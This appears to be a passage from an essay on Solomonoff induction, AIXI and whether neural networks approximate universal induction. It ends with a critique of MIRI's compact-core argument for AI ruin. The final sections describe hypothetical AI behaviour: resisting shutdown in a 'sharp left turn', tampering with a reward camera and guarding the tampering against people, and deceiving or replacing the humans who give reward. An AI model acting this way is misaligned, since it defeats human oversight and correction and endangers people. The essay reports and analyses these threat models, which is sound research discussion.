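Later agents in this line have stayed with small games. In 2026, Kim and Lee built a computable version of AIQI that predicts returns with context trees, so it needs no planner. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, three of the games from 2009. AIQI ran for 100,000 steps in each game, while MC-AIXI-CTW ran for 10,000 and simulated up to 200 futures before each move.

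### Which kinds of compactness they have

Levin search, Hutter's fastest algorithm, the speed prior and AIXItl all have a short specification and a short runnable program. Each is little more than a universal machine and a loop over programs or proofs, though two of them also need a set of axioms and a proof-checker. But none can perform well in a feasible time, except on problems with tiny solutions.

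The loop is not much of a shared core either, because AIXItl could use one policy for chess and an unrelated one for poker, with only the search that found them in common. It could also change policies between moves.

MC-AIXI-CTW comes closer to a compact core. Its program is short, it ran on a computer of its time, and it used the same learner and planner in all nine games. But Veness and colleagues adjusted its memory, horizon and amount of random exploration for each game, so some of its success came from their choices. Most of what it learned about a game was in the counts stored in its trees. In Pac-Man, each turn could add up to about 2,300 nodes to these trees, so 50,000 turns could produce more than 100 million. The short program explains how the agent learned, but explaining why it made a particular move would require examining the trees.

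## Do trained neural networks approximate universal induction?

Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW from AIXI's formula. Today's most capable general predictors are neural networks, which weren't designed as versions of Solomonoff induction, but some researchers think they approximate it. Ebtekar and colleagues see preliminary evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate it. The evidence comes from untrained networks, language models used as compressors, and networks trained on the output of random programs.

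### What random networks compute

Depending on its weights, a large neural network can compute any of an enormous number of functions that fit its training examples, and most of these give wrong answers on new inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that histograms can also represent almost any function, so this ability, which people often credit for the success of neural networks, can't explain it alone. Something else must make training settle on one of the few functions that generalise.

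In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues looked for this bias in untrained networks. *Nature Communications* published a version in 2025. They studied functions that take seven bits and return one. Each function can be written as a list of 128 output bits, one for each possible input, so there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38. Mingard and colleagues set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how far a Lempel-Ziv method, which looks for repeated passages, could compress its list.

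Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones, with a probability that fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the measured complexity. This rate matters because the number of functions grows roughly as 2^K. For example, there are about 2^70 times as many functions of complexity 100 as of complexity 30. If each is 2^70 times less likely, the two groups are equally likely overall. If the probability fell only half as fast, as 2^(−K/2), the complex group would be about 34 billion times as likely as the simple one, and a learner would nearly always end up with a complex function.

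Mingard and colleagues tested whether the bias toward simple functions matters by weakening it. In networks with a certain type of unit, they did this by drawing the starting weights from a wider range, which makes complex functions more common. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. On simple targets, networks with the strong bias made far fewer mistakes than the weakened ones. On very complex targets, both did poorly. A learner that chose uniformly at random from the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance. Even the weakened network gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability, but this was not enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions.

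To check whether training added a bias, Mingard and colleagues used Bayes' rule to combine the probabilities from random networks with how well functions of each complexity fit the data. The result closely predicted the complexity of the functions that training found, so in this small setting most of the relevant bias was present before training. They also trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 small photographs. Networks with more widely spread starting weights again did worse, but these systems were too large for the full Bayesian calculation.

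The Lempel-Ziv measure is a loose stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. It finds repetition, but it would find almost nothing to compress in the digits of π, which a short program can generate. The lists are only 128 bits long, and changing the reference machine can shift a string's complexity by more than that. Mingard and colleagues leave open whether the resemblance to Solomonoff induction is "superficial or profound", and they expect that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases well beyond simplicity.

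Later work suggests where the bias might come from. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, Gon Buzaglo and others proved in 2024 that functions a narrow network could compute take up a disproportionately large share of a wide network's possible weight settings. A wide network with random weights that fit the data is therefore more likely to behave like a narrow one. Small networks can encode small circuits directly, so narrow networks are related to short programs, but nobody has shown that the bias favours all short programs.

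Micah Goldblum and colleagues made a broader case in a 2024 position paper on Kolmogorov complexity and the no-free-lunch theorems. They showed that networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields, and that even randomly initialised language models assigned higher probability to sequences of low complexity. They concluded that real data tends to be simple and that neural networks favour simplicity, which lets one kind of model work in many domains. This would explain why networks succeed on real data. It doesn't justify the preference for simplicity, because inferring from past success that the preference will keep working already requires an inductive bias.

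### Language models as compressors

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the probabilities the predictor gives to the possible first symbols. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual symbol, divides that part according to the next prediction, and so on. The length of the final interval equals the probability the predictor gave to the whole text. A binary fraction that identifies this interval takes at most about two bits more than the predictor's total log loss. The decoder runs the same predictor and recovers the text one symbol at a time. Compressed size is therefore almost equal to total log loss, so a bound on a predictor's regret also limits how much larger its compressed files can be than those of the predictor it is compared with.

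In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2024), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues applied this method to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights that DeepMind had trained on text. Chinchilla compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3 per cent of its size, compared with about 32 per cent for the standard program gzip. It also did better than formats designed for images and audio, compressing patches of photographs to 43.4 per cent, against 58.5 for PNG, and recorded speech to 16.4 per cent, against 30.3 for FLAC.

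These figures leave out the model, which the decoder also needs. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so the compressed Wikipedia text and its decoder together are about 140 times as large as the original. Delétang and colleagues also trained a much smaller network, with about 4.8 million weights, on Wikipedia text. It compressed the same gigabyte to about 17 per cent of its original size, or about 18 per cent with its weights included. If both models kept these rates on more text of the same sort, Chinchilla would save about 87 million bytes per gigabyte compared with the smaller network, and would need about 1,600 gigabytes of text to make up for its weights. Its training text was several times larger than that.

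With its weights included, Chinchilla's program is more than a trillion bits long, and the regret bound allows M, Solomonoff's universal mixture, to lose up to that many more bits than Chinchilla. One gigabyte of text is eight billion bits, so the bound does not guarantee that M would compress it as well as Chinchilla. Chinchilla had also very probably seen much of Wikipedia in training, whereas M would start without any training data. A good compression rate is evidence that a model predicts well, but a model need not resemble a mixture of all programs to do so. It can predict well because its designers chose a suitable architecture or because it was trained on similar data.

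### Training on random programs

Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues took a more direct approach in *Learning Universal Predictors*, also published in 2024, by training networks on the kind of data that Solomonoff induction assumes. They sampled random programs, ran each one for a limited time, and trained the networks to predict the output. The best possible predictions for data from a random mixture of programs are those of the mixture itself, so a network that did this task perfectly would carry out a time-limited version of Solomonoff induction on each new sequence, without further changes to its weights. The trained networks also did well on sequences from other algorithmic sources.

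Ebtekar and colleagues caution that random programs cannot fully explain why a trained network succeeds on sequences it has not seen. A network could fit its training sequences and still make any predictions on new ones, so its success must depend partly on a bias it had before training.

In 2025, Peter Bloem tested whether this training helps with real data. He trained networks only on the output of random computations, and the larger networks predicted real data better.

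*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random choice of programs with a learned one. It trains two networks, both starting from random weights. The generator writes programs in a version of BF, the tiny programming language that Legg and Veness used to estimate Υ. The programs run on random input, and the learner trains on the bytes they output. The generator is rewarded for programs that are useful to the learner, and a penalty keeps it from straying too far from a prior that favours short programs.

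Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict, but a program can be hard to predict just by inserting random bytes. They settled on a reward that compares the change a new sequence would make to the learner's weights with the direction the weights have been moving. Sequences the learner already predicts well barely change the weights, and noise should push the weights in unrelated directions, so both should receive little reward.

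The networks had fewer than 25 million weights and trained on up to 34 billion bytes of generated data. Cowsik and colleagues then tested how well they predicted text, images, speech, melodies, DNA and mathematical sequences, without training them on any of these. In each domain, the loss fell with computing power according to a power law. Except for DNA, the exponents were broadly similar across domains and comparable to those from training directly on natural data.

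They also ran a version whose programs came from a fixed prior, with each instruction drawn at random until the program ended. This is close to Solomonoff's weighting, but the predictions improved much more slowly. None of the 164 million programs drawn this way generated the Fibonacci numbers or a geometric, quadratic or cubic sequence. The learned generator found programs for all of them within 512 rounds, while random draws would have taken more than 53,000 rounds on average to find a program for any one of them.

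Solomonoff induction gives the Fibonacci program a positive weight and runs every program, so it doesn't matter how rarely that program would appear in a sample. A network with limited training learns mainly from what appears often. The learned generator worked better because it moved away from the universal prior, which counts against the idea that a real system improves by matching Solomonoff's weights more closely.

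A third training source was artificial grammars, which produce nested structures like those of sentences. Training on these grammars worked better than self-play for text and code, but self-play did much better on images, music, audio and speech. Only the self-play learner could pick up all six test tasks from examples in its input, an ability researchers call in-context learning. It reversed strings and looked up stored pairs with nearly perfect accuracy. On addition, it got the four low-order bits of the sum right after about four examples and the high-order bits after about eight. In-context learning resembles what a universal mixture does when data rule out its hypotheses.

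Cowsik and colleagues suggest that real data teach two things: facts about our particular world, and patterns such as copying and nesting that occur almost everywhere. They model the loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

Here N is the size of the model, D_c the amount of particular information, D_u the amount of universal structure, and the other letters are constants. Self-play increases only D_u, so the B term stays fixed while the C term shrinks. The formula fits the curves, but nobody has measured D_c and D_u separately, so the fit is weak evidence for dividing particular information from universal structure.

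Natural data had some influence on the experiment, because Cowsik and colleagues used the networks' loss on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. They chose the reward after trying several at small scale. They describe the work as a controlled experiment and don't know whether the results hold for much larger networks.

### What the theory connects

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, a September 2026 paper, links M to the Bayesian treatment of models with adjustable weights. A Bayesian learner averages over all settings of the weights, and the probability this average gives to the data is called the evidence.

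The paper constructs a single program that imitates this averaging for a given model. The program uses random bits to choose a small region of the space of possible weights, then generates the next item of data from the setting at the region's centre. As it produces more data, it chooses smaller regions, each inside the last, fast enough that the error in the log probability at step t is at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, or about 1.64, however long the data. The probability the program gives to any data therefore stays within a factor of about 5.2 of the evidence.

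M includes this program, so dominance applies. For data that consist of n independent samples and meet certain technical conditions, the paper combines dominance with a theorem by the statistician Sumio Watanabe. Leaving out a smaller correction, and using natural logarithms, the result is

−log M(data) ≤ n × L_n + λ × log n + constant

L_n is the average loss of the best setting of the weights, and the constant covers the description of the model. The learning coefficient λ measures how precisely one has to specify the weights. It is half the number of weights in ordinary statistical models, but it can be much smaller in neural networks because many different settings give the same predictions. For example, if a unit's output is multiplied by zero, its incoming weights make no difference.

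Suppose a model has a million weights and is trained on a billion samples. In the ordinary case λ is 500,000, and the second term is about 15 million bits, or 15 bits per weight. If λ were only 50,000, it would be 1.5 bits per weight. A trained network can therefore hold much less information than its number of weights suggests.

The theorem shows that M does nearly as well as a Bayesian learner with a fixed model. This follows from dominance, which applies to every computable predictor, good or bad. To show that neural networks approximate universal induction, the paper would have to prove the opposite inequality, that networks do nearly as well as M, and it does not. The paper also assumes Bayesian averaging, while real networks are trained by gradient descent.

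### Can the claim be false?

Sterkenburg objects that the claim that trained neural networks approximate universal induction has no content. As an earlier section explained, any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction for some choice of reference machine and limit on computation. One example is a weather forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every day. On a machine where that rule has a one-bit program, a search that stops after the first program makes exactly these forecasts. Raising the limit adds more hypotheses, so the forecaster even appears to be an early step towards Solomonoff induction. The same description would fit the field of machine learning at any point in its history, whatever methods it used.

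He applies the objection to Mingard and colleagues' study of random networks. He finds it interesting and possibly significant that the networks favour functions that Lempel-Ziv, a popular compression method, also favours. But every predictor prefers what is simple by some measure, and he doubts that treating the Lempel-Ziv measure as a proxy for "the" universal one is useful or even meaningful. He would rather ask which kinds of data suit this particular bias.

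Some uses of the label are loose enough to support him. In *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, Barber, Young and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 for six possible rules for each of a set of small grid puzzles. They scored each rule by multiplying its accuracy by a simplicity value, which fell linearly from 1 for the shortest text to 0 for the longest. The longest rule therefore got no weight even if it was perfectly accurate, whereas Solomonoff's weights are never zero. Rewording a rule could also change its score. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not universal and depends on GPT-4 to propose the right rule.

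Ebtekar and colleagues can answer that the machine isn't a free choice, because the predictor's information vantage point fixes it before the data arrive. Sterkenburg's construction picks the machine afterwards to suit the method. Nothing a forecaster could look up in advance would single out forecasting 30 per cent every day as the shortest rule. Ebtekar and colleagues also propose a standard that a system can fail to meet. A general AI system can aim for low regret against every accessible rival, at least when its computing budget is much larger than the rival's. The ideal serves as a baseline for measuring how far real systems fall short.

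This is a good answer in principle, but nobody has yet measured the regret of a large network in this way. To do so, one could choose a machine, a time limit and a collection of programs before training the network. Each program would generate a long sequence, and the network would predict it with its weights fixed. If the network came close to universal induction over these programs, its total loss on the output of an l-bit program would be at most l plus a constant that is the same for all the programs.

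Two testable predictions follow. The total loss should level off as a sequence gets longer, and it should rise by no more than about one bit for each extra bit of program. Suppose a network keeps losing 0.02 bits per symbol on a sequence from a 60-bit program. Its total loss is only 20 bits after 1,000 symbols but 2,000 bits after 100,000, so it fails the test. Every network with a limited context will fail on some sequences, and the programs on which it fails would show how far the approximation extends. Running the same test on simpler predictors, such as context tree weighting, would show whether they pass it too.

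Cowsik and colleagues come close to this with their in-context tasks, but they report how often the network succeeds, not how its loss compares with program length. The test is even harder on natural text because nobody knows the shortest program for the text. One can only compare a network with particular alternatives and count everything each of them needs.

### Where the bits are

The Hutter Prize, which Marcus Hutter launched in 2006, rewards people who compress a file of Wikipedia text, now one billion bytes long, into fewer bytes than previous winners. The rules count the size of the program together with the compressed data. Otherwise, a contestant could store the whole file inside the program and submit an empty archive, just as a contrived reference machine can give a particular sequence of a million coin tosses a one-bit code. The rules also limit memory and running time.

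In 2024 Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll won the Hutter Prize with a total of 110,793,128 bytes, about 11 per cent of the original file's size. The total to beat was about 116.7 million bytes when the contest moved to the larger file in 2020. Chinchilla's 8.3 per cent would win easily if the contest did not also count the model's 140 gigabytes of weights.

The winning program combines the predictions of many small models and adjusts them after every bit. The decoder starts from the same state and makes the same adjustments as it recovers the text, so the compressed file doesn't have to store what the models learn. Fabrice Bellard's NNCP does the same with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It reduces the file to about 107 million bytes, including a program of less than a million bytes, but it needs too much computation to qualify for the prize.

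Nearly all the bytes in these entries therefore encode what the program failed to predict, such as an unfamiliar name or a writer's choice between two equally good words. The total is also an upper bound on the file's Kolmogorov complexity, for a reference machine much like an ordinary computer.

The same accounting applies to a large language model. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published in December 2024, describes an open model with 671 billion weights, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Andrej Karpathy's llm.c, which trains a small language model with about 1,000 lines of C, is a useful comparison for the training program. The sizes below assume 40 bytes per line of code, one byte per weight and four bytes per token.

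| Item | Approximate size in bytes |
|---|---|
| Minimal training program | 40 thousand |
| Weights of DeepSeek-V3 | 670 billion |
| Training text of DeepSeek-V3 | 60 trillion |

The weights are about 17 million times as long as the minimal program, and the text is about 90 times as long as the weights. DeepSeek's real training code is much longer than the minimal program because it has to coordinate thousands of processors, but even a million lines would take only about 40 million bytes, less than a ten-thousandth of the size of the weights.

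In principle, anyone with the training code, the training text and the random choices made during training could rebuild the weights exactly. The Kolmogorov complexity of the weights is therefore at most the combined length of these three, nearly all of which is text. Someone with only the 40,000-byte program can't rebuild the weights, however much computing power they have, because the program does not contain the text.

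Programs that generate their own training data are different, as with DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned to play Go from the rules by playing against itself. Cowsik and colleagues, citing work by Marc Finzi and colleagues, note that the program that generates AlphaZero's games is short, while the trained network is vastly larger because it stores what the program learned. The network's weights therefore have a short description, but getting from that description to the weights takes an enormous amount of computation.

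Cowsik and colleagues' learner comes closest to this for general prediction. Its weights came only from code and random numbers, though they used web text and DNA to help choose its settings. It can learn to add from a few examples in its input, but it cannot name the capital of France unless the input contains the answer.

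## Does a short specification imply a compact core in real systems?

Cowsik and colleagues' self-play learner picked up ways of learning but no facts about our world. Some writers on AI risk expect ways of learning to matter far more than facts. They think general intelligence has a compact core, that training will eventually find it, and that a system with it will quickly become capable in many fields while keeping whatever goals training happened to give it. If they are right, an AI system could become dangerous suddenly.

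### The argument in five premises

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the best-known version in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. His colleague Nate Soares developed it the same year. Neither derives it from AIXI. Yudkowsky relies more on probability theory, expected utility and human evolution. Combined with Hutter's claims, their reasoning makes an argument with five premises:

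1. The ideal reasoner has a short specification. Hutter holds this, and in an interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Marcus Hutter*, he claimed that a single equation can describe intelligence.
2. Real systems are competent to the extent that they approximate the ideal, so they share its structure. Yudkowsky writes that a "relatively simple core structure" explains why complicated cognitive machines work.
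3. Training finds this structure because it is simple and pays on every task. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, compares good capabilities to an "attractor well", because many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully.
4. Once a system has the structure, it works in many domains at once. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, describes general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory, although evolution never selected them for either.
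5. Nothing equally compact picks out the intended values, so capability spreads further than alignment, the match between a system's goals and the ones its makers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares both hold this.

Soares illustrates the conclusion with a fictional company, OpenMind, which successfully trains AI systems in video games to let certain characters switch them off, to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. Then one system starts to generalise far beyond its training, which Soares calls a "sharp left turn". Its skill at avoiding wishful thinking carries over, but its willingness to let people switch it off does not, because staying on helps with almost any goal.

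Two critics reject the picture of intelligence behind the argument. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks intelligence is more like evolutionary fitness than momentum, as he explained in his 2018 essay *Realism about rationality*. Momentum has an exact definition that holds everywhere. Fitness is a useful concept too, but what makes an organism fit depends on countless details of its body and surroundings. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, holds that a capable mind consists mostly of a large stock of tools and knowledge. On his view, progress comes from adding to the stock piece by piece, so no single discovery should put one system far ahead of the rest.

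Earlier sections showed that the first premise is true given a reference machine, a horizon and a reward. But it concerns only a definition, so the case for a compact core in real systems depends on the other four premises.

### An ideal engine and real engines

Physics has a famous example of a short ideal and complicated machines. A heat engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and passes the rest to something cold. In 1824 Sadi Carnot showed that the two temperatures alone limit how much work the engine can get. In modern notation, the largest possible fraction is

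1 − T_cold / T_hot

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that runs on steam at 100 °C and releases its waste heat at 20 °C can turn at most about 21 per cent of the heat into work.

Carnot's efficiency formula doesn't mention pistons, valves or boilers. Asimov Press' *Limit Thinking* contrasts Carnot's extremely simple imaginary engine with James Watt's steam engine, which had many moving parts. Watt built his engine without the theory, decades before Carnot wrote. The theory later explained why Watt's engine was better than Thomas Newcomen's earlier one. Watt's separate condenser allowed a larger difference between the hot and cold temperatures.

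Genewein and colleagues make a similar comparison, noting that thermodynamics does not directly supply a recipe for a modern combustion engine and that AIXI theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. An ideal can therefore set a limit on every machine of a certain kind without describing how any of them works. Heat engines share some structure, since each needs a hot side and a cold side, but knowing this doesn't tell anyone how to repair one. In the same way, every good learner must let evidence affect its predictions, and every good agent must let predictions affect its actions. This is uncontroversial, but it is too little to explain why skill in one field should carry over to another.

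The fact that no one can build AIXI does not by itself rule out using it as a limit. Norton (2022), in *How analogy helped create the new science of thermodynamics*, points out that Carnot's theory succeeded even though it depends on a contradictory process, one that must stay in perfect balance while also changing. But engineers can calculate Carnot's limit, whereas nobody can calculate AIXI's.

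### Obeying a law without containing it

Soares likens the structure behind good thinking to the laws of arithmetic, which are short and hold for apples, money and anything else people count. The comparison also shows that systems can obey the same laws through different mechanisms. For example, one machine could add numbers from 0 to 99 by looking up each answer in a table of 10,000 entries. Another could add one column at a time and carry, using a table of only 200 entries, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry. Both obey every law of addition within this range, but only the second can add larger numbers.

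The finite table of actions that comes close to AIXI's Legg-Hutter score shows that, for intelligence in general too, a system can match the ideal's behaviour without sharing its mechanism. Yudkowsky could reply that this is why generalisation matters, and that since a table fails on new cases, a system that keeps succeeding on them must contain something more like the carrying procedure.

In the transcript of a 2021 conversation by Ngo and Yudkowsky, he makes a related claim, that the human brain is large "but the coherence in it is simple" and that whatever explains its success is far smaller than the brain. This claim is about the size of the explanation, and a short explanation can cover very different mechanisms. Natural selection explains both eyes and wings in a few sentences, but a person who studies how an eye works learns almost nothing about flight.

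Ngo argued in the same conversation that even powerful abstractions become messier in the real world, which predictably makes them less applicable. He asked for successful predictions that Yudkowsky had derived in advance from expected utility theory. Yudkowsky answered that the theory predicts, for example, that people want some things more than others and try to get them by means they think likely to work, but that such predictions are too obvious to impress anyone. He added that natural selection and humans are the only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from.

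Ngo's request was reasonable. Yudkowsky's examples are correct, but they do not favour a compact core over Hanson's account, because a mind made of many separate tools would also have strong and weak wants.

### What departures from the ideal cost

The best reply in defense of the second premise is that departures from the ideal reduce performance. Yudkowsky makes the general case in his 2018 essay *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*. Carnot's limit applies to every engine, whether or not its builder knows about it, and any difference between a real engine and the ideal, such as heat loss, is a place to look for improvements. Likewise, he argues, every incoherent way of choosing is equivalent to a strategy that some other strategy beats. A system under strong pressure to perform would therefore lose its incoherences one by one.

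Under log loss, the pressure towards ideal prediction is strong when a system is far from the ideal and very weak when it is close. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.8 for rain and a forecaster says 0.6. The error adds an average of 0.13 bits to her log loss per forecast, which soon adds up. If she improves to 0.78, the error is a tenth of the size but adds only about 0.002 bits, less than a seventieth as much. A system with limited computing power that is already close to the ideal may well do better to use its computation elsewhere.

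The pressure also acts on results, without indicating which mechanism would improve them. Yudkowsky's essay weakens the premise further with an example showing that a limited system can do worse by copying one piece of the ideal. Someone who cannot remember their path through a maze can get out by keeping their left hand on the wall, provided that walls connect the start to the exit. Suppose the maze's owner truthfully says that the next right turn lies on the shortest route. Taking it could put the walker beside a separate island of walls, which they might circle forever. The walker would be wiser to ignore the advice and stay with the left-hand rule.

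Yudkowsky draws a different lesson, that knowing about the shortest path may inspire someone to write a mapping app that beats the left-hand rule. That is also true. Both the app and the rule get people out of mazes, and the app comes closer to the ideal, but they have almost nothing in common as mechanisms. The second premise is therefore plausible if it means only that competent systems behave roughly as the ideal would, but it doesn't follow that they contain the same parts.

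### Would training find the core?

Even if a compact core exists, training has to find it. The main reason to expect that it will is that a general improvement helps on many tasks at once. Suppose a network trains on 1,000 kinds of task. A better way of weighing evidence that saves 0.01 bits on each kind saves 10 bits in all, while a special trick that saves a whole bit on one kind saves only that bit. Yudkowsky argues that when a system has a faulty way of forming beliefs, its predictions fail, and training corrects the fault in a way that fits with everything else the system has learned.

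This argument shows that training would keep a general mechanism once it found one, but it doesn't show that training could find one. A short program may be worthless to a learner if it takes too long to run. The chess program that searches every line of play is short and perfect, but it would never finish choosing its first move, so training would have no evidence that it plays well. Training rewards what works within the available computation, and the earlier results on Levin search and Hutter's fastest algorithm show how much time stored knowledge can save.

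A program can also be short and quick to run but very hard to find. Imagine 50 switches and a lamp that lights when an odd number of certain switches are up, but nobody knows which switches count. Stating the answer takes only 50 bits, one for each switch. But any other choice of switches, even one that is wrong about a single switch, predicts the lamp correctly on exactly half of all settings. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, makes many small changes that each reduce the error slightly, so it gets almost no guidance here, as Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues demonstrated in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017). Solving simultaneous equations gives the answer from slightly more than 50 observations.

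Learning to reason is probably not much like the lamp, because getting slightly better at it usually helps slightly. But whether small steps lead all the way to a compact core depends on the training method, and can't be determined from the length of the core. Ebtekar and colleagues leave the question open. They report a result by Arthur Jacot that links a measure of the size of a network's weights to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function, but note that it is unclear whether practical training methods keep this measure small.

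Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from evolution, which found general intelligence by blind trial and error. Soares points out that humans, a product of this process, now far outperform other animals in airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity. This shows that an undirected process can reach general intelligence, but it is weak evidence that the process does so easily. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas only one lineage has built machines. A defender can reply that the first species to reach general intelligence leaves little room for a second. With only one case, it's hard to tell whether that is the reason or whether general intelligence rarely evolves.

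The history of AI is more informative but does not clearly favour either side. In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky said that Hanson's arguments against rapid progress had failed because researchers could get powerful systems just by using far more computing power. He conceded that he had missed this too, because he had focused on self-improving AI. The success of scaling suggests that a simple learning method can produce powerful systems. It does not show that what the method learns is simple, and DeepSeek-V3's weights are millions of times longer than a minimal training program.

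Genewein and colleagues report a trend closer to Hanson's view. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about three each year, which they attribute mostly to accumulated small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs such as the transformer. Ebtekar and colleagues regard it as an open question how much of the transformer's design is a historical accident and how much follows from the task of predicting language. If the task largely determined the design, other research groups starting from scratch would eventually arrive at something similar, as one would expect if training and design were both converging on a compact core.

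### AIXI as a collection of specialists

The fourth premise is that the core would work in many domains at once. Sceptics of simple general intelligence object that AIXI does not work this way and is general only because it already contains every specialist. Its formula includes every program, and therefore every narrow predictor of chess, weather or protein folding. The programs that gain weight depend on the data, so chess data favour different programs from poker data.

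Hutter illustrates how a huge collection can have a short definition by imagining a library of all possible 500-page books. A short program can print the whole library, so the library contains almost no information, although a selection of its books can contain a great deal. Ebtekar and colleagues use Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel" in a similar way. Directions to one particular book in the library would generally be as long as the book.

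A computer that tried programs in order of length would have to go through about 2^1000 of them to reach a 1,000-bit program. A real system therefore cannot search every possible program. It must store the specialized programs it needs or spend time and data learning them, and each one adds to its length. The formula can stay short only because it ignores limits on computation, as Legg's theorem on the length of powerful predictors showed for prediction.

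AIXI favours shared machinery wherever it makes the description shorter, so the objection goes too far if it implies that AIXI never uses it. Suppose the shortest separate programs for chess and poker take 1,000 bits each, while a single program can play both with a shared search routine of 600 bits and 400 bits of rules for each game. The shared program takes 1,400 bits and the separate pair takes 2,000, so the shared program gets 2^600 times as much weight. If two domains have nothing in common, AIXI favours separate programs just as strongly. AIXI's formula therefore doesn't settle whether competence in our world has a compact core. That depends on how much structure the tasks in our world share, and on whether a system can use that structure quickly enough.

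The human brain has specialised regions for faces and navigation, and practising chess or typing develops further specialised circuits. This suggests that what works across domains may be mainly the machinery that builds these circuits. The core would then be a learning procedure, and each new skill would still take time and experience.

Bensinger's examples fit this account fairly well. People can do astrophysics only after years of education, and people who lived 50,000 years ago had much the same brains and no astrophysics. The human brain must also contribute something general, because a chimpanzee given the same education does not learn astrophysics. This counts against the reply, which Soares mentions, that culture rather than anything in the brain might explain humanity's lead over other animals. Knowledge and learning ability are both necessary, but the human case does not show how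 small the learning machinery is.

Ngo adds, in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, that AI has already solved several "grand challenges", including chess, with systems much less general than people had expected to need. Each case shows that high performance in one field doesn't require a general core. Systems without a core might therefore do a great deal of valuable work before any system with one appears, in which case the sharp left turn would come later, when the world is better prepared for it.

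### The goal that fits in one line

AIXI's formula leaves the source of its reward open. Soares similarly writes that the attractor well for capable systems has a free parameter, which is what the system is optimising for. Yudkowsky argues that training would correct beliefs but not goals, because a false belief leads to failed predictions, while a goal that agrees with the intended one in every training example brings no penalty, even if the two differ everywhere else. His example is evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and produced people who use contraception.

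But one goal, "maximise the reward signal", is as compact as AIXI itself. It is a complete instruction, and AIXI's formula defines an agent that follows it. The fifth premise is therefore wrong if it means that no compact goal exists. However, this goal differs from the one the designers intended.

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits both the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward is the number the camera reads. The designers want the agent to believe the first. The agent can test the second by holding a card marked "1" in front of the camera.

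The test resembles pulling the uncertain lever in the game used to explain AIXI. Suppose the agent normally receives a reward of 0.6 per step. If the first hypothesis is true, the test wastes one step. If the second is true, the card raises the reward to 1 for all remaining steps. Once the agent has more than about 1,500 steps left, it does better on average to run the test even if it gives the second hypothesis a probability of 1 in 1,000. In this set-up the card works, because the reward comes through the camera. The agent then has a reason to stop anyone from removing the card, and Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable agent would compete with people for the resources it needs to protect its reward.

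Yudkowsky's list contains the same worry. He writes that when people generate the reward, an agent can also get a high reward by deceiving or replacing them. He adds that no known function of what a camera sees is high only in worlds that are safe for the people outside its view.

The argument needs several assumptions, some of them doubtful. Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent has no strong initial bias towards the hypothesis that its designers prefer, that testing sacrifices little reward, and that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty over a long enough horizon. An agent that counts only the next few rewards would not find the test worthwhile. Cohen and Hutter had already proposed another kind of agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). It judges each plan by whichever plausible hypothesis predicts the worst result, and it can hand decisions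 to a human mentor. If one plausible hypothesis predicts that tampering ends badly, this agent leaves the camera alone, but it also avoids harmless experiments.

Alex Turner raised a more basic objection in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. AIXI explicitly plans to get more reward, but most trained systems aren't given reward as something to plan for. Instead, reward changes the network's weights during training, which strengthens whatever behaviour came before it. A dog that has learned to sit for treats need not want to control the supply of treats. A trained network might come to pursue reward as a goal, but we can't infer this from the training method alone.

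Yudkowsky largely agrees with this. Another item on his list is that even hard training on an exact measure does not make a system pursue that measure in new situations. This is a problem for the five-premise argument, because trained systems that shared all of AIXI's structure should seek reward as AIXI does. If their goals instead come from accidents of training, they share only part of that structure, perhaps its way of predicting and planning. The conclusion could still be true, but the second premise would have to specify which parts of AIXI carry over and why its goal does not.

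### Whether values could spread as well

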